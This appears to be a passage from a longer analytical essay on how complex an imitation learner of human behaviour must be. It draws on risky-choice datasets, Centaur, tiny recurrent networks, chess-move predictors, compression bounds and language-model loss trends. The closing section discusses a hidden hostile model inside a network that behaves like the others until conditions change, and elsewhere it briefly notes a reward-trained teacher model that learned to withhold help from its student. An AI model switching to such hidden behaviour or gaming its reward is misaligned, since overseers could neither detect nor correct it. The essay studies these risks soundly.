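The task counts don't apply directly to human writing either. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide a collection of human writing into tasks, or how to measure its diversity. One could count each author, each author in each mood, or each kind of conversation as a task. By some of these counts, a large collection of text contains far more than 32,768 tasks, but the threshold for people could also be far higher, since people differ in many more ways than eight numbers can describe.

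The largest omission in these experiments is world models. Predicting a weighted sum or a ball from an urn doesn't require a description of a world in which someone acts, so the experiments don't measure how much weight networks give to such descriptions. The new tasks also came from the same source as the training tasks, so a new regression task differed only in its hidden numbers. An imitation learner may have to predict what a commuter does in her first bus strike, a situation that none of its records cover.

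## Measurements on datasets of human decisions

Unlike the experiments on small neural networks, records of real decisions can provide evidence about how complex people are. If a short model predicts people almost as well as the best possible model, an imitator does not need most of the long models. To judge whether a short model is that good, we need to know the best possible model's log loss, which is above zero if people act partly at random.

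### The share of what can be predicted

Accuracy alone doesn't reveal how good a theory is. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55% accuracy would be a striking success for share prices and a very poor result for the movements of planets. They propose a measure called completeness, which is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive guess that a theory captures:

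completeness = (naive error − theory's error) ÷ (naive error − lowest achievable error).

The lowest achievable error can be estimated with a lookup table, which predicts the average answer other people gave to exactly the same question. This works only if many people have answered each question.

In the main example, 179 students in Zurich looked at 50 lotteries, each with two possible outcomes, and named the smallest sure payment they would prefer to each one. The naive prediction of that payment is the lottery's average payout. Expected utility theory adds one adjustable number, which lets the value of money grow more slowly or more quickly than the amount. Cumulative prospect theory has four adjustable numbers. It treats gains and losses separately and allows for people giving too much or too little weight to probabilities.

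| Predictor | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory reduces the error by 36.43 out of a possible 38.23, or 95%. This percentage is approximate because the gap between the theory's error and the table's is smaller than the statistical uncertainty in either. The theory therefore predicts almost as well with four numbers as the table does with fifty. Most of the remaining error arises because students gave different answers to the same lottery, and no model given only the lottery can predict those differences.

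Theories of other behaviour are much less complete. Fudenberg and colleagues also asked people to make up sequences of eight coin tosses, and then predicted the eighth toss from the first seven. A naive guess of 50% has a squared error of 0.25, and the lookup table, with an entry for each of the 128 possible beginnings, reduces this only to 0.2441. The better of two published theories achieved 14% of that improvement. A table with just eight entries, one for each possible number of heads so far, achieved 59%. Because this short table did much better than the theory, the theory's failure doesn't show that people are too complex for a short model.

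### What looks like randomness

The lowest achievable error depends on what the record contains. Suppose the commuter follows the rain model, half of all mornings are wet, and nobody has recorded the weather. Her choices then look like coin tosses, and the best possible predictor has an average loss of 1 bit a day, compared with 0.47 bits if the weather were recorded. The missing weather data causes the extra loss, even though it looks like randomness in her choices.

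Something similar happened with the lotteries when Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to five lotteries and predicted each group's answers to the other 45. The lookup table's error fell from 65.58 to 55.45, so part of what had looked like random variation was a stable difference between people. The comparison is rough because the test data differed.

A prior can help an imitator find structure in the recorded data, but it can't reduce the loss from real randomness or from facts the record leaves out. Completeness measures how much of that structure a theory captures, so a theory can be 95% complete and still predict individuals badly.

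### Accurate or merely flexible?

A theory might also score well because it could have fitted almost any data. Fudenberg and colleagues left open whether this explained prospect theory's 95% score. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore introduced a companion measure, restrictiveness, which is high when a theory fits artificial data badly. The ideal theory is both complete and restrictive, but the two measures don't determine whether a more complete theory is better than a more restrictive one.

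*Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) scores each theory by its description length, which is its log loss on the data plus a penalty that grows with the range of datasets it could have fitted. One simulation compared a version of expected utility with a theory that changes only how people weigh probabilities. Both have two parameters, but the penalty was 2.7 bits for expected utility and 7.4 bits for the other theory. When expected utility had generated the data, the description-length method identified it 99% of the time, compared with 68% for testing on held-out data and 48% for two standard methods that count parameters.

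Cueva then applied the method to real answers from the study that supplied the Zurich lotteries. It favoured short models of how people weigh probabilities over richer versions of prospect theory. This agrees with Fudenberg and colleagues' fitted values, which gave almost straight curves for money. Two of prospect theory's four parameters seem to account for most of its predictive accuracy.

Completeness also scores a theory only at its best setting, which is a problem. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead averages the error over all the settings a theory allows, weighted by the probability the theory assigns to each. A theory that predicts well only at one improbable setting then gets a low score, much as a low prior weight limits a good model's influence in a Bayes mixture.

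### Ten thousand gambles

Fifty lotteries can't reveal patterns that appear only in other kinds of choice. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reported what was then the largest experiment on risky choice. It had 9,831 problems, each a choice between two gambles, while the largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300. The researchers used the data to compare theories of increasing flexibility. They kept the structure of each classic theory but let a neural network learn its curves, then tested the results on problems the networks hadn't seen.

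| Model | What it can take into account | Problems where it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Learned expected utility | A learned curve for money | 81.4% |
| Learned prospect theory | Learned curves for money and for probability | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each kind, blended according to both gambles | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | Anything about both gambles | 84.8% |

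The ranking depended on the amount of data. With a few hundred problems, as in earlier experiments, handwritten theories tended to predict best. The best of them was BEAST, which combines a gamble's average payout with four kinds of mental simulation. Learned curves for prospect theory could outperform every handwritten version of it with a fifth of the data, or about 2,000 problems. Learned curves for expected utility needed about a quarter. The unconstrained network needed more data than these constrained ones, but with the full dataset it outperformed BEAST and all the classic theories.

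We would expect this if a longer model overtakes a shorter one once the record is long enough. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychological theories may have stayed simple because the datasets were small, and that larger datasets will require more complex theories.

The extra complexity improved on learned expected utility by 3.4 percentage points. The largest single gain came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. The Zurich students had priced one lottery at a time, so their answers were unlikely to show this effect. A theory can therefore be nearly complete on one dataset but miss something important in another.

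Peterson and colleagues needed a flexible, unconstrained network to discover the pattern, but a more constrained model with a shorter description could then predict it. They designed this model, the mixture of theories, using problems where the network did much better than prospect theory. It has two curves for money and two for probability, and small networks set the blend. If one gamble is better than the other in every outcome, the model predicts a fixed probability that people will choose the worse one. It had slightly lower squared error than the unconstrained network and needed less data.

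### One model for 160 experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a model meant to predict behaviour in any psychology experiment that can be described in words. A model of gambling, by contrast, can't predict how people learn categories or explore new options. The team built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They rewrote the data from 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 participants made 10.7 million choices, as English transcripts and called the collection Psych-101. They then added parameters equal to 0.15% of Llama's own and trained them to predict the participants' choices.

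Centaur was trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. The baselines were Llama without the extra training and 14 specialised models from psychology, which together cover most of the experiments. The average log loss per response was 0.44 nats for Centaur, 0.56 for the specialised models and 0.58 for Llama. These losses correspond to a typical probability for a person's actual response of 64% under Centaur and 57% under the specialised models. Centaur did better than the specialised model in all but one experiment.

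The comparison favours Centaur in one respect. Binz and colleagues fitted each specialised model with one set of parameters for all participants. Centaur's parameters are also the same for everyone, but its input includes each participant's earlier choices, so it can adapt to an unusual person. Some of its advantage may come from adapting to individual differences, and specialised models fitted to each person might capture some of these too.

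Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments outside Psych-101:

- In one, participants had to find treasure with magic carpets. Psych-101 contained the same task with spaceships. Centaur's loss was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for the specialised model.
- In another, participants chose repeatedly among three options with unknown rewards. Psych-101 had similar tasks with two options and with more than three. Centaur's loss was 0.42. The specialised model, fitted to a task with two options, had a loss of 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 for guessing evenly.
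- In a test of logical reasoning, a subject that Psych-101 excluded, Centaur's loss was 1.65 and Llama's was 1.92. A loss of 1.65 means a typical probability of about 19% for the answer a person gave, roughly what an even guess among five answers would achieve.

Centaur's advantage in new situations therefore seems real but uneven. A smaller version, built on a language model with 8 billion parameters, performed well on experiments similar to its training data but less reliably on unfamiliar ones.

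*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises the interpretation of such results, arguing that nobody can properly evaluate a fine-tuned language model's performance in experiments without carefully examining its training data. The objection is fair for the headline figures, since the held-out participants took part in the same experiments as the people in the training data. The tests outside Psych-101 answer part of the objection, but the magic-carpet task differs from a training task mainly in its story, and the reasoning test, which is furthest from the training data, has the weakest result.

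The critique also questions how much we can infer about the way people think from a model's accurate predictions. Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, not the theory itself. For an imitator, it matters less whether the model reaches its predictions the way a person does, as long as those predictions stay accurate in new situations.

Binz and colleagues found that a much smaller model could match Centaur on one task, in which participants saw four experts' ratings of two products and chose one of the products. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. On a measure of fit where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. As with the gambles, the large model was most useful for improving a smaller one. The researchers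 looked at choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule hadn't, then replaced the strict rule with a weighted blend of its two parts. The blend scored 71.7, though it helped that they fitted it to each participant separately.

### Networks with a handful of units

*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025), published on the same day as the Centaur paper, took nearly the opposite approach. Recurrent networks, which include LSTMs, keep a running memory, and in these tiny networks it consists of only a few numbers. A network with a single unit would store one number about the commuter, such as how strongly she currently leans towards the bus, and raise or lower it after each trip.

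Ji-An and colleagues fitted such networks to individual monkeys, rats, mice and people in six reward-learning tasks. In a typical task, one of two options is rewarded more often, and at some point the better option changes without warning. The network takes the previous choice and its result as input and predicts the next choice.

For the animals, the best networks had between one and four units, and larger ones did no better. They outperformed more than 30 classical models from psychology, including models that learn optimally from the rewards. For people, the best networks had 5 to 20 units, and 50 units gave similar results. Even networks with two to four units beat every classical model with the same number of remembered quantities. The improvements were consistent, though some were small.

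A model with a small memory can still take a long description. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, while the classical models have 2 to 10. The networks therefore needed 500 to 3,000 choices from one subject to outperform the classical models, but the people in these experiments made only 150 to 200 each.

A rough calculation shows why this is too few. The penalty for 80 adjustable numbers is about 290 bits over 160 choices, at half a bit per number for each doubling of the record. If each choice is among three options, even assigning equal probability to every option loses only 254 bits on the whole record. One person's record is therefore too short to justify a separate network, unless the network starts with some information about people in general.

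Ji-An and colleagues first trained a large "teacher" network on all the subjects, then trained a tiny network for each subject to reproduce the teacher's probabilities on that subject's data. For a mouse in one task, the tiny network needed 350 choices to beat the best classical model, compared with 3,000 without the teacher. The final model of each individual is small, but training it required a larger model and many other subjects' data.

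### Why one model is huge and the other tiny

| | Centaur | Tiny recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|
| What one model covers | 160 experiments and all their participants | One subject in one task |
| What it sees | An English transcript with the instructions | The last choice and its result, already in numerical form |
| Size | 70 billion parameters | 1 to 4 units for animals, 5 to 20 for people |
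| Main test | New participants | Held-out choices by the same subjects |

The two results are compatible because behaviour within one simple task can have a short description even if no short model covers every task. The main work a tiny network avoids is identifying the task, since Ji-An and colleagues decided which facts mattered and gave the network only those. Centaur has to learn from English sentences that a spaceship and a magic carpet play the same role.

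If we take file size as the description length, a simplicity prior strongly favours the specialised models over Centaur. Llama takes up about 280 billion bits at the four bits per parameter used for training. Centaur saves about 0.19 bits per choice over the specialised models, or roughly 2 million bits over all of Psych-101. At that rate, it would take more than a trillion choices to offset Centaur's size.

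The file size is only an upper limit on the description length, though. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur in a single pass through the data. Anyone who had Llama and the training program could rebuild the added parameters by predicting each batch of choices and then training on it, so the only added description length would be the log loss accumulated along the way. The 10.7 million choices are too few to justify Llama's own complexity, but the far larger record of human writing that Llama learned to predict does justify it. Centaur therefore shows that a complex model learned elsewhere can improve predictions of human choices, but not that an imitator with only those choices should start by giving such a model much weight.

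### Predicting chess moves

Laboratory tasks are simple by design, so they may make people look simpler than they are. Chess is a richer test because players constantly face new positions, and online platforms record millions of their games. The Maia project trains networks to predict the move a human player of a given strength will make, rather than the best move.

Its latest version, Maia-3, appeared in May 2026. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on modelling individual players, calls it the most accurate predictor of human moves. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested Maia-3 on 884,049 positions from fast online games. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which a network can easily memorise, and moves made when a player was short of time.

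| Model | Parameters | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original Maia | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | 57.1% |

Within the Maia-3 family, a model with 16 times as many parameters predicts 1.7 percentage points more of the human moves. A better design makes a larger difference, since the small Maia-3 has less than a quarter of Maia-2's parameters but predicts 3.4 points more of the moves. Part of this improvement comes from matching the design to the geometry of the board, which is a form of prior knowledge.

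Earlier positions also help, and Maia-2 doesn't use them. The previous moves reveal what a player is planning, even though only the current state of the game determines what can legally happen next. Monroe and colleagues found that giving the network the last seven positions improved its accuracy substantially, but adding earlier ones made no significant difference. In *Otter* (2026), a version of another model that used only the position predicted 47.6% of moves, and the full version, which also uses the game's history and information about time, predicted 55.2%. Anyone who had only the first version might have attributed those 7.6 points to human randomness.

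The ceiling on accuracy must be well below 100%. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that the same amateur doesn't always play the same move in the same position. If a player chooses between two good moves with equal probability, a perfect model will be right only half the time. A lookup table could measure this ceiling if positions recurred often enough, but most positions after the opening are new. Researchers can instead use the best flexible algorithm, as *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) suggests for economic data. The algorithm's accuracy is a lower bound on the ceiling, and a later model may raise that bound.

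This uncertainty makes it hard to tell how complete Maia-3 is. Suppose a random guess is right 5% of the time. Maia-3 would be about 95% complete if the ceiling were 60%, but only 69% complete if it were 80%. In the second case, there would still be a lot of structure for a more complex model to find. Both ceilings are invented, and we can't tell from the accuracy figures which is closer to the truth.

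Some of the patterns that a general model misses are specific to individual players. *Matilda* reports that earlier researchers gained 4 to 5 percentage points by training a separate version of Maia for each player, but needed at least 5,000 games from each. With about 1,000 games, the general model often did better than the individual versions. Other attempts gained less. For example, *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) improved Maia-2's average accuracy by only 0.5% in this way.

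*Learning to Imitate with Less* describes a new player by relating her to a set of prototype players, whom the network has already learned about from their long records. The network can then start making predictions specific to her from about 20 of her games. As with the teacher network, most of the information about how people differ comes from other people's records, so the new player's games are needed only to place her among them.

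## Evidence from language models trained on human text

Writing is the largest record of human behaviour, so a base language model, a network trained only to predict the next token of text, is the largest imitator of people so far. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data.

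The usual score for a base model is its average log loss per token on a test text, also known as log-perplexity.

Most people only use language models that developers have trained beyond the base model with reinforcement learning. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), this second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless. The resulting model is no longer a pure imitator, because an answer can earn a high reward even if nobody in the training data would have written it. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage, so it measures only how well the base model imitates.

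One base model has to predict recipes, court judgments and teenagers' diaries. We saw that a program that predicts many different demonstrators well behaves as though it gave prior weight to each of them. Base models are therefore good evidence that a general imitator needs many models of how people *behave*. We can start to estimate how complex those models of behaviour are by counting parameters.

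### The cost of 70 billion parameters

As with the models of the commuter, a complex model of text is worth its description length if it reduces total log loss by more than that many bits. A model with 70 billion parameters, the size of the Llama model behind Centaur, takes 1.12 trillion bits at 16 bits per parameter. If the text has 15 trillion tokens, the model must save about 0.075 bits per token over a rival of negligible size to make up for its own size. Against a rival with 7 billion parameters, which takes 0.11 trillion bits, it must save about 0.067 bits per token.

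These savings are small. A model that gives equal probability to each of 50,000 possible tokens has a loss of 15.6 bits per token, while a typical language model has a loss of about 3. With this much text, a simplicity prior would not rule out a very complex model, even if it measured complexity crudely by counting parameters.

On a short text, the model can't save enough bits to make up for its own size. With a billion tokens, it would have to save 1,120 bits per token, which is impossible because guessing evenly among all possible tokens uses only 15.6. The same problem appears in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023), which used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, to compress other kinds of data. Chinchilla reduced pieces of images to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, and speech recordings to 16.4%, compared with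 30.3% for FLAC. But these figures leave out the model's own 140 gigabytes, and each dataset was only about one gigabyte.

The results for images and sound are still informative about Chinchilla's prior. A network that had learned only the habits of writers would not be expected to predict pixels well, so training on text somehow led Chinchilla to give weight to patterns that are not specific to text.

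### Encoding the text as training proceeds

Stating the parameters directly is wasteful. An untrained network has as many parameters as a trained one, but it can be described with only its design and the number that seeds its random starting values. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) uses an older method, prequential coding, that takes advantage of this. One could also use this method to rebuild Centaur's added parameters from the training data.

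A sender and a receiver start with identical copies of the untrained network. The sender encodes each batch of text using the network's current predictions. The receiver decodes the batch, and both train their copies on it in exactly the same way. At the end, the receiver has the whole text and the trained network, although the sender never transmitted any parameters. The total number of bits sent is the sum of the losses during training, or the area under the training curve.

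Early batches take more bits to encode than they would have with the finished network. The sum of these extra bits estimates how much information the network took from the text. The extra bits also play much the same role as log₂(1/w) in Solomonoff's bound, since they are needed because the best model isn't known at the start.

Finzi and colleagues applied this to Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of computing. The estimated information in a model grew with about the square root of its size, so a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, had absorbed only about three times as much information. Rounding each parameter to four bits still gave a shorter description at Pythia's sizes, but the trend suggests this would reverse at 20 or 30 billion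 parameters.

The prequential method does so badly on small models because the sender must transmit all the training data, including randomness the network cannot learn to predict. For example, a network trained on a million tosses of a fair coin soon predicts one half every time and learns nothing more, but the sender still has to transmit every toss, at one bit each. Subtracting the finished network's total loss is meant to remove these bits. However, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Requential Coding* that the difference is only a rough estimate, because there is no actual code of that length from which one could rebuild the network.

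They provide such a code by changing what the network trains on:

1. The network, called the student, generates possible batches of text from its own predictions. The receiver can generate the same batches because both sides use the same random seed.
2. A second network, the teacher, has usually learned from real text. It accepts one of the student's batches, using a rule that makes the accepted text follow the teacher's probabilities.
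3. The sender transmits only the number of the accepted batch. Both sides train their copies of the student on it and repeat the process.

The number takes few bits to send if the teacher and student nearly agree. On the coin tosses, the code would grow very little once the teacher and student both gave heads a probability of one half, because any batch of tosses would work. The student's predictions end up close to the teacher's, and the receiver never needs the teacher.

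Qiu and colleagues can describe language models trained at the efficient ratio of training tokens to parameters in close to one bit per parameter. A model with a billion parameters therefore has a description of about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, which is offset by saving 0.05 bits on each of its 20 billion training tokens. They also found that, among models with the same loss, larger ones had shorter descriptions, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to complexity, as it was in the experiments on small networks.

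A billion bits is far more than the 1,000 bits of the demonstrator in the earlier examples, and far less than the 10^14 bits that Christiano guessed for a true model of a person. The comparison with Christiano's figure is loose, since a model of this size is certainly not the true one, but it does show that an imitator can predict human writing well with a description 100,000 times shorter. It also supports a modest version of the second step in Christiano's argument. To predict human writing this well, a learner had to be able to reach models that take up to a billion bits to describe, and the text was long enough to justify them.

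How much structure a learner can find also depends on its computing time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) estimates the structure in a dataset that a learner with limited time can learn. In one of its tests, the data come from a table with hidden entries, and the estimate applies to learners with far too little time to try every possible combination of those entries. A description length measured on today's networks likewise depends on what those networks can compute.

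### From compressed size to future errors

The guarantee that Wilson uses limits how much worse a model with a short description can do on new cases than on past ones. Applying it to language models is difficult because neighbouring words are not independent. An earlier approach treated each whole document as one observation. But language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so the guarantee was informative only if researchers compressed a model more than 100-fold, which ruined its predictions. Finzi and colleagues instead keep the context of each training token fixed and ask how well the model would predict if that one token were drawn afresh. With high probability, the average loss is at most

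training loss + C ln V + √(2C) + Σ√C + rounding loss.

C is the model's compressed size in nats divided by the number of training tokens, and V is the number of possible tokens. Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The √(2C) term comes from mixing a small uniform probability over all tokens into the predictions, which limits the loss from any single token. The last term is the accuracy lost by rounding the parameters.

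In their typical case, V is 50,000, there are 20 tokens per parameter, and each parameter takes three bits after rounding, so C is about one ninth. The four added terms are roughly 1.2, 0.5, 0.03 and 0.1 nats, or 1.8 in total. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the upper limit on the loss for fresh tokens is 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for giving every token equal probability. The model typically gives the actual token a probability of 14% in training, and the theorem guarantees a typical probability of at least 2% for fresh tokens, compared with 0.002% under equal guessing.

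This guarantee is loose, but impressive for a network with billions of parameters. Qiu and colleagues used their shorter descriptions in a related bound and got the tightest guarantees so far for models of this size. Their bound also improves as models grow, because the description gets shorter relative to the training data.

The fixed contexts are a serious restriction for an imitator because the theorem covers fresh tokens only in contexts like those of the training text. It doesn't limit the loss in a situation nobody has written about. Finzi and colleagues also acknowledge that it covers single tokens, not whole passages that the model writes itself, where errors can compound.

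### How much of the text a model memorises

A network could predict its training text well by storing it, like the model that lists the commuter's last 1,000 choices. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a network can store. They trained networks on random data, which contain no patterns to learn, so any success at predicting them must come from memory. The amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models.

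At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter model could store 252 billion bits. Suppose its average loss on the 15 trillion training tokens is 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, per token. Storing all the detail it fails to predict would take 43 trillion bits, about 170 times its capacity. The model can still memorise passages that occur very often, but it can't have memorised most of its training text. Nearly all of its advantage over guessing must come from patterns that hold across many texts.

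Morris and colleagues also trained networks on increasingly large datasets of real text. The networks memorised individual texts until their capacity was full. With more data, they memorised less of each dataset and began to generalise. This resembles the switch from recalling training tasks to handling new ones.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar test on small transformers and found about 0.8 bits per parameter, rather than 3.6. It measured how much the networks did store, and they might have stored more with a different training method. At 0.8 bits per parameter, the large model could hold even less of its training text, which would strengthen the conclusion.

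The different ways of counting lead to very different descriptions of the same 70-billion-parameter model:

| Way of counting | Bits per parameter | Total (billions of bits) | Saving per token that repays it over 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters as stored in training | 16 | 1,120 | 0.075 bits |
| Parameters rounded to four bits | 4 | 280 | 0.019 bits |
| Storage capacity (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 252 | 0.017 bits |
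| Student and teacher code (Qiu and colleagues) | About 1 | 70 | 0.005 bits |

The last row extrapolates by applying a rate from models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter to a model trained on more than 200. The extra training may well have put more information into each parameter. Even so, a complex model of human writing can probably be described in far fewer bits than its file size suggests.

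### The fall in prediction loss in 2026

Until recently, the leading developers seldom published the losses of their base models. Pachocki released OpenAI's figures in November 2026 to argue that developers should agree on common limits based on loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical next-token probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%.

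The difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is 0.08 nats, or 0.115 bits, per token. Over 15 trillion tokens, a reduction of that size would offset 1.7 trillion bits of added model complexity, which is more than the size of the 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter. The reduction from 0.91 to 0.76 nats would offset another 3.2 trillion bits. So at the scale of the largest training sets, the preference for simple models still allows considerably more complex ones.

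In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

The sudden improvement may not mean that imitators of humans became much better at predicting humans. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, and AI probably wrote much of it. To that extent, the demonstrator is an earlier AI system, whose output may be easier for newer models to predict than a person's. Newer models have also trained with more emphasis on code, which could lower their loss on this text without improving their predictions of other human writing, such as diaries.

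A test on open models makes the second worry less serious. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov took the base models behind 19 reasoning models and measured their losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, all more recent than the models' training data. The losses on the three sets correlated strongly, so a model that predicts code better usually predicts other text better too. It is unknown whether this holds for OpenAI's models, and recent web pages also contain AI writing.

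The timing of the change is also uncertain. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison if the figures don't correct for it. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. The post calls this doubtful but possible, since OpenAI admits that the test set is small.

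gw (2026) argues in the forum post *gw's Shortform* that the steep part of the curve is a period of catching up rather than a new, faster trend. On this view, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This explanation fits the long flat stretch before the steep part, in which the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. More data from 2027 should help decide between the two views.

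As with chess moves, we don't know how far these models are from the best possible predictor. If the lowest achievable log-perplexity on OpenAI's test were, hypothetically, 0.6, the model at 0.76 would have closed 59% of the gap between GPT-3.5 and the best possible predictor. If the lowest were 0.4, it would have closed only 39%.

### What training by reward adds

Capabilities can improve a great deal without the base model getting better at predicting text. Ivanov estimated how open models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results, depend on base-model loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. This is about 52% of the rate for the best open models, which improved by 13.3 points a year (95% confidence interval for the percentage, 35% to 75%).

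OpenAI's plateau in base models is further evidence for this. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to models that reason at length before answering. Such reasoning doesn't lower the base model's loss, according to overfeed.news' summary of Pachocki's post.

The effect of later training matters for any argument that imitators are safe because people are. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model its knowledge and later training lets the model access it. If that is all later training does, the final system might still resemble the people it learned from. But reward can also favour behaviour to which the base model assigns low probability. For example, the teacher model that Cohen, Hutter and colleagues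 trained learned to say nothing to its student. A finished chatbot's behaviour is therefore weak evidence about how a pure imitator behaves, and pretraining loss is equally weak evidence about how the chatbot behaves.

### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers have asked language models to answer surveys or forecast the results of experiments. These tasks are a more direct test of how well a model predicts people than predicting the next token of a document.

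Models predict averages well. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), had GPT-4 simulate participants in 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. Its predictions of 476 treatment effects correlated at 0.85 with the real effects. For studies unpublished when its training data ended, the correlation was 0.90, so the model wasn't simply recalling the results.

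Individuals are harder to predict than groups. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted participants' answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced them two weeks later.

A broader test was less encouraging. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Toubia and colleagues, 2025) simulated real people using their earlier answers, then compared each simulation's answers with the person's own on 164 outcomes across 19 new studies. The average correlation was only about 0.2. Detailed personal data helped the simulations capture differences between people, but did little to improve predictions of exact answers or of averages.

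The simulated answers also varied less than the real ones, which is a common failure. Suppose 60% of a group support a policy. A model that answers "support" for every member is right 60% of the time, the best possible score if it knows nothing else about them. But it imitates the group badly, because it leaves out the 40% who disagree. Its log loss would be very high, since it gives their answers almost no probability. The models in these tests had gone through later training, which doesn't reward them for reproducing the full range of human opinion, so the narrow spread may not come from the base models.

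All three studies used models well behind those of late 2026, and newer ones may do considerably better. The gap in accuracy between predicting groups and predicting individuals will probably persist to some degree, because a short record contains little information about how a person differs from others.

### Rivals that average loss cannot reveal

Low loss on human text shows that a network has learned a great deal about what people write, but not which other models it would use if circumstances changed. Large errors on rare cases hardly affect the average loss. Suppose that on one token in a billion, one network gives the actual token a probability of one half and another gives it one in 1,000. Their average losses then differ by 0.000000006 nats per token, and OpenAI publishes its losses to only two decimal places. Removing a hostile model that has so far made the same predictions as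 the others would not change the measured loss at all.

Measuring the network's description length doesn't help either. If a switch to some other behaviour took 1,000 bits to describe, it would be one part in 70 million of a 70-billion-bit description, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the estimates above. The compressed size also doesn't distinguish between kinds of content. A billion bits could consist mostly of facts, turns of phrase and habits of particular groups of writers, or they could include a compact model of the world in which those writers live.

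The mathematical results at a log-perplexity of 0.76 are hard to explain if the best networks have learned only surface patterns, even allowing for later training. They also show that a small change in average loss can accompany a large change in ability. The typical probability of the next token rose by only seven percentage points between GPT-4 and the model with that log-perplexity.
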